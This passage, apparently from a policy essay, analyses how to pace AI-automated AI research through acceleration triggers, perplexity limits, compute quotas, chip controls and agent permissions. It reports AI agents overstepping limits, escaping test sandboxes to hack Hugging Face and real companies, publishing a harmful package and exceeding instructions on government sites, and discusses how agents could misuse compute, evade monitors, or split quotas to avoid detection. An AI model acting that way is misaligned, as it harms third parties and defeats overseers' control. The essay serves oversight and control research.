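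People who accept the speed-up still disagree about its cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's line on Epoch's index got about twice as steep in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's line did the same in late 2025, even with the unreleased models excluded. Each company has doubled its pace once, and nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, AI agents need not have caused the change, and there is no particular reason to expect another one.

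METR partly agrees, since it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, but it attributes most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits METR's graph quite well. Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence on causes, so the public cannot settle the question. People at METR also disagreed with one another, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

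### Whether Anthropic and METR measured the same thing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, defined as a sustained twofold acceleration. In September 2026 Anthropic found that it had not met this threshold. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. About six weeks later METR published its figure of nearly two.

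They were measuring different things. METR's 1.9 is the change in pace from every cause, on well-specified tasks. Anthropic's yardstick counts only the part that AI causes. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The extra pace is 0.9, so AI's part would be

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72,

and the acceleration attributable to AI would be about 1.7 times. With the ends of METR's confidence interval in place of 1.9, the same sum gives 1.4 and 2.4. Anthropic's "not yet" and METR's "about double" can therefore both be right.

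This offers little comfort, because METR thinks AI's contribution grew over the year, so an average since October 2025 probably understates the latest months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted by thezvi, thinks the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appears to have been crossed. Hyperdimensional notes that Anthropic warned in its amended S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the definition. Companies can face legal claims for misleading investors, so this warning probably deserves more weight than a blog post.

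The yardstick leaves too much room for argument to work well as a trigger. A better trigger would fix in advance the baseline period, the benchmarks and the method of dividing credit. Someone outside the company would do the calculation, perhaps an embedded evaluator who can see the unreleased models, and the control would take effect when the company could no longer rule out a doubling. On METR's interval, this trigger would have applied to Anthropic by November 2026. It would also produce false alarms, which are a serious drawback if the control is expensive.

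Some controls can avoid the problem by applying all the time. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced on November 30 covers any new frontier model, so nobody has to estimate a speed-up first.

### Shared limits based on perplexity

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that several developers could share, based partly on perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

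log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower loss is better. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a held-out part of its own codebase. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, it converts to the typical probability that a model assigns to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
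|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate a model in the lowest range, and how to attack one another's arguments that it is safe, before anyone first uses it. He also wants a first limit that nobody crosses until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

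There isn't much time to negotiate this. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. Pachocki attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

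Models saturate a coding or mathematics benchmark within a year or two, but perplexity remains useful because there is always more text to predict. It also measures the base model directly, regardless of how much of the research AI did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, told followers that perplexity was a better basis for pacing than compute alone because so much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

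Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a measurement: developers use different data, it doesn't correspond to any task, it misses progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go.

The third is the most serious for a trigger. thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar perplexity. In between, OpenAI developed reasoning models, which greatly improved what its systems could do. A perplexity limit would have missed almost all of this improvement, and a developer close to such a limit could stay under it by using its compute for reinforcement learning.

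Comparing different companies' models is also hard, partly because companies split text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of text equally well, each has the same total loss, say 200. But if one splits the text into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing the loss by bytes instead of tokens gives 0.20 for both. The results still depend on the choice of text. A developer that trains on a lot of code will score well on code, and one that trains on material resembling the test will look better than it is. A company can't easily test its rivals' models on its own private codebase, but an outside body could keep a secret collection of recent, unpublished writing and run the test itself.

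OpenAI's graph is also in doubt. thezvi reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects its shape is a measurement artefact, though thezvi doubts that Ord is right. thezvi also reports that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. And because the floor is unknown, equal drops can't be assumed to mean equal gains in ability, since a small drop near the floor may correspond to a large gain.

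Pachocki also concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which capabilities would appear at which value. A limit of 0.70 would therefore mark a place to stop and look rather than a known danger. That is still useful, provided that capability tests run alongside it.

### Leaving room for the delay between tests

Any trigger that depends on tests will be out of date between them. A common measure of capability is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete reliably. Anthropic says this length has recently been doubling about every four months. Suppose a rule forbids some use of any model that can do 12-hour tasks, and the developer tests every three months. A model that scores just under 12 hours today could be well over the limit before the next test. The alert has to come early enough that one more testing interval of growth ends at 12:

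alert × 2^(3/4) = 12, so alert = 12 / 2^0.75 ≈ 7.1 hours.

The answer depends heavily on both numbers. According to Anthropic's own figures, the length of task its models could complete rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later, doubling every 2.7 months. It reached 12 hours the following year, doubling every four months. The older industry-wide trend was a doubling every seven months.

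| Task length doubles every | Test twice a month | Test monthly | Test every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11.4 hours | 10.9 hours | 8.9 hours |
| 4 months | 11.0 hours | 10.1 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 2.7 months | 10.5 hours | 9.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

If the results take a month to arrive, the developer should add that month to the interval. With quarterly tests and a four-month doubling time, the alert then comes at 6 hours, half the limit. Testing more often lets a developer keep working normally until much closer to the limit. The formula assumes smooth growth, and a jump like the one some people see at Mythos could take a model past both the alert and the limit at once.

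The measurement also has a ceiling. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. If the length of task a model can manage doubles every four months, it goes from 12 hours to 16 in about seven weeks, so a limit set much higher than 12 hours would soon be impossible to check reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, and METR has already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Until someone builds longer tasks, a rule should treat a reading at the ceiling as over the limit.

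### Approving a range of changes in advance

Some regulators in other fields approve a set of changes to a product before they are made. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in 2022. For AI software, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. A company whose software finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, provided the retrained software still finds at least 95% of the fractures in a test set. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company can make that change without a new application.

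The American nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 lets a plant's operator make changes without a licence amendment unless they alter the plant's technical specifications or meet any of eight criteria. One criterion is a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the plant's safety analysis covers. Another is the possibility of a different type of accident from any in the analysis. The operator evaluates the changes, keeps the records and sends the regulator a summary at least every 24 months.

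A developer could have a similar arrangement. Suppose the fictional developer's models gain 29 points a year on a capabilities index, the slope dprkay reads from METR's graph. That is about 1.1 points per checkpoint. An approval might cover every checkpoint within 3 points of the last one an assessor reviewed, as long as the agents keep the same tools. Two checkpoints would go straight into use and the third would need a review, so the assessor would return every six weeks. The rule has to compare each checkpoint with the last reviewed one. If it compared each checkpoint with its predecessor, the developer could gain 14.5 points over 13 checkpoints without a review.

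However, the analogy fails in an important way because both approvals rely on a fixed description of the system to decide whether a change is routine, and a general model has no such description. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, and an X-ray program has one intended use. By contrast, Pachocki says he does not know what capabilities the next range of perplexity will bring. If asked whether a much stronger model creates the possibility of a new type of accident, an honest developer would nearly always have to answer yes. The change plans also keep a device within its intended use, while an AI developer usually changes a model to extend what it can do.

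The nuclear rule also relies on the operator's engineers to evaluate their own changes, under inspection. At an AI company, the agents may have written the change, the test and part of the evaluation. An advance approval would therefore have to require that the tests stay outside the agents' control, and it should lapse if an agent becomes able to edit them.

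## Controlling access to compute

Every experiment, training run and agent needs chips, and inside a company the job scheduler allocates them. Compute is therefore what a developer can restrict most directly once a trigger has fired. Cloud companies, chipmakers and governments can also impose limits from outside, though they see much less of how the chips are used.

### One job on the cluster

Suppose the agent with the speed problem runs at the fictional developer. It has rewritten part of the training code and plans to train a small model with it. A careful process would have six steps.

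1. The agent requests 64 chips for 12 hours. That is 768 chip-hours, or about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP.
2. The scheduler checks the agent's credential and looks up its checkpoint, its project and the engineer who answers for it.
3. The agent declares a purpose from a fixed list. Here it is a timing test that will keep no weights.
4. The scheduler adds the 768 chip-hours to what the project has already used this month and compares the total with the project's quota.
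5. The scheduler starts the job, refuses it or holds it for a person. It holds any training job above 10^24 FLOP.
6. The scheduler logs the request and the decision, and later adds the chip-hours the job really used and the files it wrote.

The declared purpose is the weakest step, because the agent writes it and could lie. But the developer can compare it with what the job actually does.

The quota has to limit the whole project as well as each agent. One agent with 64 chips would need about 450 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. If 500 such agents pooled their allowances, they would get there in 22 hours, and no single job would look large. According to IFP, agents have already cooperated to take over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, when they compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026.

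The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a system OpenAI has since built that does part of this job. Control Room gives every research task an identifier, including reinforcement-learning experiments, tests and data processing. Before a model answers, the software running it requests permission from Control Room, which denies the request if someone has stopped the task. Any task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. The model stops generating within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The delay occurs because the software caches each permission and reuses it for a short time before requesting a new one.

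If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, all requests to models stop until it is working again. One fault can therefore halt a lot of research, but letting requests through during an outage would give a misbehaving agent a reason to break the system. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside Control Room. That check is essential because Control Room cannot stop jobs that bypass it.

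### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Control Room operates when a model generates an answer. Pretraining mostly has the model predict text that already exists, so it needs a separate check. It is also the easiest kind of work to check, because a company does few large pretraining runs, plans them well ahead and can calculate their FLOP in advance. The scheduler can require approval before the first step and again whenever the run restarts from a saved checkpoint.

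Reinforcement learning uses compute for both training and inference (running a model to get output), since the model's attempts at its tasks are inference. A quota that counted only training compute would leave out the attempts. An agent can also do harm during the attempts, because it may be running code and using tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had counted frontier reinforcement-learning runs among its highest-risk work for this reason. An approval should therefore cover the compute for training and inference, along with the agent's tools.

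As agents work, they make a stream of small inference requests, far too many for people to approve one at a time. A developer can instead give each project a budget of chip-hours and keep a way to stop the whole project at once.

### How an undeclared training run might show up

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that by the time agents automate most of a developer's internal research and engineering, the developer be able to detect agents misusing large amounts of compute. The recommendation came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants. One concern in the paper is that an agent could use chips meant for experiments to study ways past its monitors, to contaminate training data or to copy itself to new machines. It might also compromise the servers, so that the developer no longer knew what code was running on them.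 The paper compares this to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists.

The paper lists compute limits on experiments and monitoring among the possible tools, but it doesn't work out a detection method. One method might be to check for unexpectedly large files. For example, an agent at the fictional developer could declare a timing test but actually fine-tune a large model to evade the monitors. To keep the result, it would have to store the model. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a timing test wouldn't need to write a file that size.

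*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. The developer can compare these readings with the results of ordinary timing tests.

An agent that bypasses the scheduler leaves no job to inspect, so the developer also needs to compare total chip use with the total in the job logs. Suppose the developer infers from power meters that every chip in the fictional fleet was busy, but the logged jobs account for only 98% of that use. Engineers might attribute a gap that small to crashes and restarts, but the unlogged 2% would supply 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks.

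Automatic classification is less useful than its reported accuracy suggests. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 5% of each kind of job, and 10 of the 10,000 jobs the developer runs in a day are undeclared training runs. It would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 500 false alarms. The real task is also harder than the one in those tests, because most jobs on an AI company's cluster already involve AI.

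Clymer and colleagues add that these tools must withstand models that try to subvert them, unless strong evidence shows the models are trustworthy. So the logs should go to storage that agents cannot edit, and at least one measurement should come from equipment that agents cannot reach, such as a power meter. Clymer and colleagues also call for a plan for restricting agents' access after suspicious activity and shutting them down if necessary.

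### What a share of the cluster buys

At full capacity, the fictional fleet reaches 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the California and New York laws, in

10^26 / (3.46 × 10^24 per day) ≈ 29 days.

That is about 69 million chip-hours. If the developer limits automated research to 5% of the fleet, the agents would need 29 / 0.05 = 580 days, or about 19 months, to complete one frontier-scale training run. This looks like a severe restriction.

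But more efficient algorithms weaken this limit, just as they weaken a legal compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that algorithms become three or six times more efficient each year. The table shows how long a 5% share would take to train a model as good as one that needs 10^26 FLOP today.

| Start of the run | Threefold yearly gain | Sixfold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 580 days | 580 days |
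| In one year | 193 days | 97 days |
| In two years | 64 days | 16 days |

To keep the original restriction for two years, the developer would have to cut the share from 5% to 0.56% at the lower rate, or to 0.14% at the higher one. A 0.14% share is about 140 chips, enough to run two of the agent's timing tests at a time. A quota that tight would block a lot of harmless work. Ansari cites a similar warning that, with metering on chips, thresholds low enough to catch dangerous small models would disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

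A quota set as a percentage also loosens whenever the company buys more chips, and one set in chip-hours loosens whenever the chips get faster. A quota in FLOP avoids both problems, but better algorithms still loosen it. The simplest remedy is probably an expiry date. If a quota lapses every three months unless someone recalculates it, efficiency gains at the rates in the table will weaken it by 24% to 36% by the end of each period. The quota might also slow these gains, because some of them come from the research it restricts, but it can't slow gains from other companies and universities.

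### Gates on training runs

A quota limits the total amount of compute. A gate holds one particular run until someone has shown that it meets a condition.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning and put its largest planned frontier reinforcement-learning run on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that researchers could study the model's behaviour and test the safeguards before scaling up. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the large run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

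OpenAI's case shows that a developer can stop its biggest run for at least ten days and keep working. It is weak evidence of how strict the gate was, because OpenAI chose the run, wrote the requirements and judged whether it had met them.

The safeguards also use compute. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, though this varies widely between workloads. If half of the fictional fleet were doing monitored inference, the monitors would need 10,000 chips, a tenth of the fleet. A developer short of chips has a strong reason to monitor less, so a rule that requires monitoring should state how much monitoring is needed.

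In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more general rule, under which any frontier reinforcement-learning run would need structured safety documentation before it could continue. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

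*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by the reporter 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered flaw that might undermine the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

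The single veto is a good feature because one doubtful reviewer can stop a run that others support. The automatic pause also improves on the August procedure, in which staff had 30 minutes to show that an alert was false and were expected to pause the activity themselves if they couldn't. But the reviewers all work for the company whose run they are judging, and some presumably want the results. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they do not govern the agents already in use inside the company. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it, but was unsure it would be enough.

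OpenAI had partly done this by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal deployment, and another before it was released to customers. If Control Room refuses every agent task that lacks an approved justification, the review requirement no longer depends on people remembering to apply it.

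*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and gave pretraining researchers security tasks. The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria before they could return to their old jobs. This condition applies to staff, and it may hold up better than a fixed pause because it ends when they finish the work.

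InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that later in the year Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any security incident. The fictional fleet delivers about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. Unless the chips sit idle, such a delay moves that compute to other work, and the effect on the development loop depends on what that work is.

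A company that holds back a run also risks falling behind one that doesn't. According to InfoCom, OpenAI complained that its pause hurt its competitive position and that it could not tell whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, want shared standards requiring every developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. They leave open how anyone would enforce these standards and what role governments would play.

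### Checks by cloud providers

A cloud company that rents chips to a developer can see some of what the developer does and can cut off its access. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, chip types, power use and network traffic for billing and fraud detection, and they suspend customers who break their terms.

Governments could build on this with "know your customer" rules like those for banks. The provider would find out who owns the customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. A 2023 American executive order, revoked in January 2025, called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers and reports when they trained large models. Ansari describes a further proposal in which the provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. With chips like the fictional developer's and a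 threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a warning at half the threshold would come at about 35 million chip-hours.

The obvious way to evade such controls is to split a training run into smaller jobs. BLOOM, an open language model, took about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP to train. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, a customer could in theory hide a run of that size as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. Detecting this would require rival providers to share customer records, which raises privacy and commercial secrecy problems. But some ways of splitting the work make training slower and more awkward, so a fast-moving company may not find it worthwhile.

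### Building limits into chips

Hardware limits could in principle work wherever the chips are, but they vary widely in how ready they are. Ansari's taxonomy grades 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement mechanisms on one scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or production system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no new research, those that "require R&D" lack working prototypes, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

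| Mechanism | Grade | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud usage records | Currently deployable | Providers collect them for billing |
| Cutting off a cloud customer | Currently deployable | Providers do it routinely |
| Classifying workloads | Currently deployable with cooperative customers, near-term against evasion | Classifiers tested without an adversary |
| Customer identity checks | Near-term | The 2023 order as a precedent, no coordination between providers |
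| Chip location by software | Near-term | Suitable security features on the H100 |
| Tamper-resistant metering on the chip | Requires R&D | Counters built for debugging |
| Off-switches in the chip | Requires R&D | Detailed designs |
| Joint approval of a run by several parties' cryptographic keys | Speculative | No prototype |

Location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds to return, the chip can be no further away than

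distance = (300,000 km per second × t) / 2.

A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 km of the server. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without copying the chip's secret key or relaying its signals from somewhere nearby. Brass and Aarne, whose work Ansari summarises, estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. A chip's location reveals whether it is in a forbidden country, but not whether it is training a model there.

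Metering would track more directly how chips are used. The cheapest design adapts the counters that chips already have, though Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because the chip's low-level software can access them. Another spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, each of which stops its part of the circuit when a licence runs out. A third passes all the chip's data through a separate processor in a sealed case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip.

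One estimate in Ansari's review is that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and that it would take another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If efficiency triples every year, a compute cap chosen at the start would be about 420 times looser after five and a half years.

The security need not be perfect. Ansari argues that for companies, cheating only has to cost more than complying, while for governments that attack their own chips, the attack has to leave evidence that an inspector can find. The political objections are harder to resolve through engineering. Whoever can switch off another country's chips has great power over it, so importing countries have strong reason to refuse such chips. The leverage also depends on a handful of firms making nearly all advanced chips, and that concentration may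 end before the development work is finished.

IFP recommends preparing anyway. Its proposals include public test sites for verification hardware, a fully verifiable data centre, and stronger American chip controls from Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency. These are sensible investments, but none will restrict the development loop in 2027.

### Limits on inference

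Rules that count only training compute leave out much of the loop, since agents do their research through inference. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the main compute thresholds in Europe and America all ignore inference compute. In the paper's hypothetical example, a system trained on 10^24 FLOP matches one trained on 10^26 because it reasons for longer or tries each problem many times. A 5% share of the fictional fleet could perform 10^24 FLOP in less than six days.

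Ansari grades another 20 mechanisms, this time for governing inference, and finds that 15 have a commercial basis already in production. Here "currently deployable" means only that the underlying technology is on sale, not that it would satisfy a regulator, so the advantage over the hardware results may be smaller than it looks. Most of the mechanisms graded as ready also depend on the cooperation of the deployer, the party that runs the model, and no mechanism is adequate when the deployer is a highly capable state. A second rater checked seven of the 20 grades, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two, so individual grades could easily shift by a step.

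When a developer uses its own model internally, it is also the deployer, owns the logs and can retrain the model. A frontier company knows more about its own systems than any regulator does, though it is not a hostile state. Customer checks offer little help. A provider can investigate a few large customers who rent thousands of chips for months, but requests to a model arrive in huge numbers and often come from other programs.

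It is hard to tell from outside a company what its inference is for. Training and inference leave different patterns of power and network use, although reinforcement learning mixes the two. But an agent debugging a customer's website and an agent debugging the next model's training code may use the same weights and chips, and outsiders cannot distinguish them by measuring electricity use. The developer can mostly tell them apart using job identifiers, which link each request to a named project. A limit on research inference therefore has to start from the developer's own records, with hardware readings used to check the total.

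### Moving compute to other work

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to "pace" automated AI development. IFP objects that the word is vague enough to cover many policies. It uses the word for its own proposal, which is to move staff and compute to other work once automated research passes a threshold. That work could include safety, products for customers and preparing society for the effects of AI. IFP says capabilities might still improve much faster under such a policy than they do now.

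Suppose research agents use 50,000 of the fictional developer's chips and the policy requires the developer to halve that number. The other 25,000 chips supply 600,000 chip-hours a day. At the earlier price of $2 an hour, selling those hours to customers would bring in $1.2 million a day, which the company would lose if it had to switch the chips off. A company that can earn money from the restricted chips has less reason to fight the restriction or cheat, which seems to me the best argument for letting it sell the hours.

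It is hard to verify that a company has really moved its chips from AI research to other work. The company could move them back overnight, or call a research project a product. Some customers are AI developers, so compute sold to them may go back into AI research. Safety work is also hard to separate from work that makes models more capable, because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning can do both. OpenAI's researchers weren't trying to evade a law, but they had already shifted experiments to other model classes when the company restricted Astra in August.

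A workable rule would probably limit the category that is easiest to define, such as total compute for agents that modify training code or run training experiments, and let the company decide how to use the rest of its compute. IFP leaves open which activities the threshold should cover and whether the government should influence where the resources go.

### Ways around the limits

No cap on the size of single runs will restrict small experiments. The agent's timing test uses 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, so the developer could run about 90,000 like it with the compute for one run at 10^26 FLOP. If one of them reveals a way to train twice as efficiently, the next large run gains as much as it would from twice as many chips. A quota on total research compute limits the number of experiments, but it can't selectively block the one that leads to such a gain. Gates on large runs are still useful because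 many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, and the developer has to pass the gate to test them at scale.

A developer can also train a large "teacher" model, keep it private and use its outputs to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. The smaller model may stay below a legal threshold. An internal quota handles this better than a per-model threshold because the teacher's compute counts towards the total even if the developer never releases the model.

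Cloud checks don't cover a company that owns its data centres, as the fictional developer does, or one that rents from a provider in a country without such rules. Inspectors can visit known sites, and power use or infrared images can help them find large undeclared ones, but power use alone doesn't show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The government can manage this problem with a large domestic developer because it knows where the developer is and can demand its scheduler records. For a foreign developer, most of the tools that work today are export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

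Training spread over many sites would weaken even these. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that the machines in one project exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Milton Mueller, the most sceptical writer in Ansari's review, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's computers. His claim is too strong for now, because nobody has shown that scattered machines can keep up with frontier training, and companies that want to move fast still concentrate their chips in enormous data centres.

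## Setting what AI agents may do with tools and networks

An agent can do serious damage with very little compute. One machine can delete a dataset or upload private files to an outside server in seconds while staying within any sensible chip quota. Narrow permissions can prevent this. Security engineers usually set them by the principle of least privilege, which gives each agent or person only the access needed for the present task.

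This principle is hard to apply to research agents. Delaney and colleagues note that internal models often have access to training infrastructure, safety evaluations, model weights, security controls and private code. An agent that automates research needs much of this access to change code and run experiments. But the same access would let a misbehaving agent poison the data or corrupt the graders that shape the next model, and the damage could build up before anyone found it.

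### Four boundaries that failed in 2026

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep agents away from the internet and the company's own systems. In July 2026 it was running these tests with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so containment depended on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents looking for answers to the test reached the internet on July 8 through an internal service provided for installing software. By July 13 they had broken into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, partly by using credentials that people had left exposed online. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began containing it the next day.

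Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken control of the software service. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on July 7, but agents were on the internet again the next day. Most of this account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis, but Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13.

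After the attack, OpenAI began limiting research jobs to approved network destinations. High-risk jobs are no longer allowed to reach the live internet, either directly or through another service. Two independent layers of network control enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to prevent a job from changing its own limits.

In response to OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on July 30 disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. One model attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world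 systems during testing* (2026). Another published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the system wasn't part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reports that none of the affected organisations had noticed the incidents before Anthropic told them.

Anthropic called this a failure of operational security, but it also found fault with the models. In a September assessment, it said Claude had shown "biased reasoning", tending to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow task. By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, and all four involved tests built by the same outside partner. It had also paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones while it strengthened its defences, according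 to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

OpenAI had another failure on September 20. An agent in a training run was supposed to answer a search question using a stored, offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot for help. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety case had assumed both that the model "could not access the live internet" and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and the second was partly right because staff did receive an alert. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* adds that the automatic stop failed to trigger and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours later.

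OpenAI abandoned training of that model, added a second layer of blocking and restricted web requests to approved sites. It also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Because this control is defined by a permission, the use of tools, rather than by model version, it covers each new checkpoint in the top class without anyone having to decide whether it counts as a new model. The wording is ambiguous, since "with tool-use" could apply to all three activities or only to inference, and the press mostly reported a halt to training. A legal rule would need to resolve that ambiguity and include a test for "most capable".

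The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the pause to OpenAI's disclosure a few hours earlier that agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. In one case an agent found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

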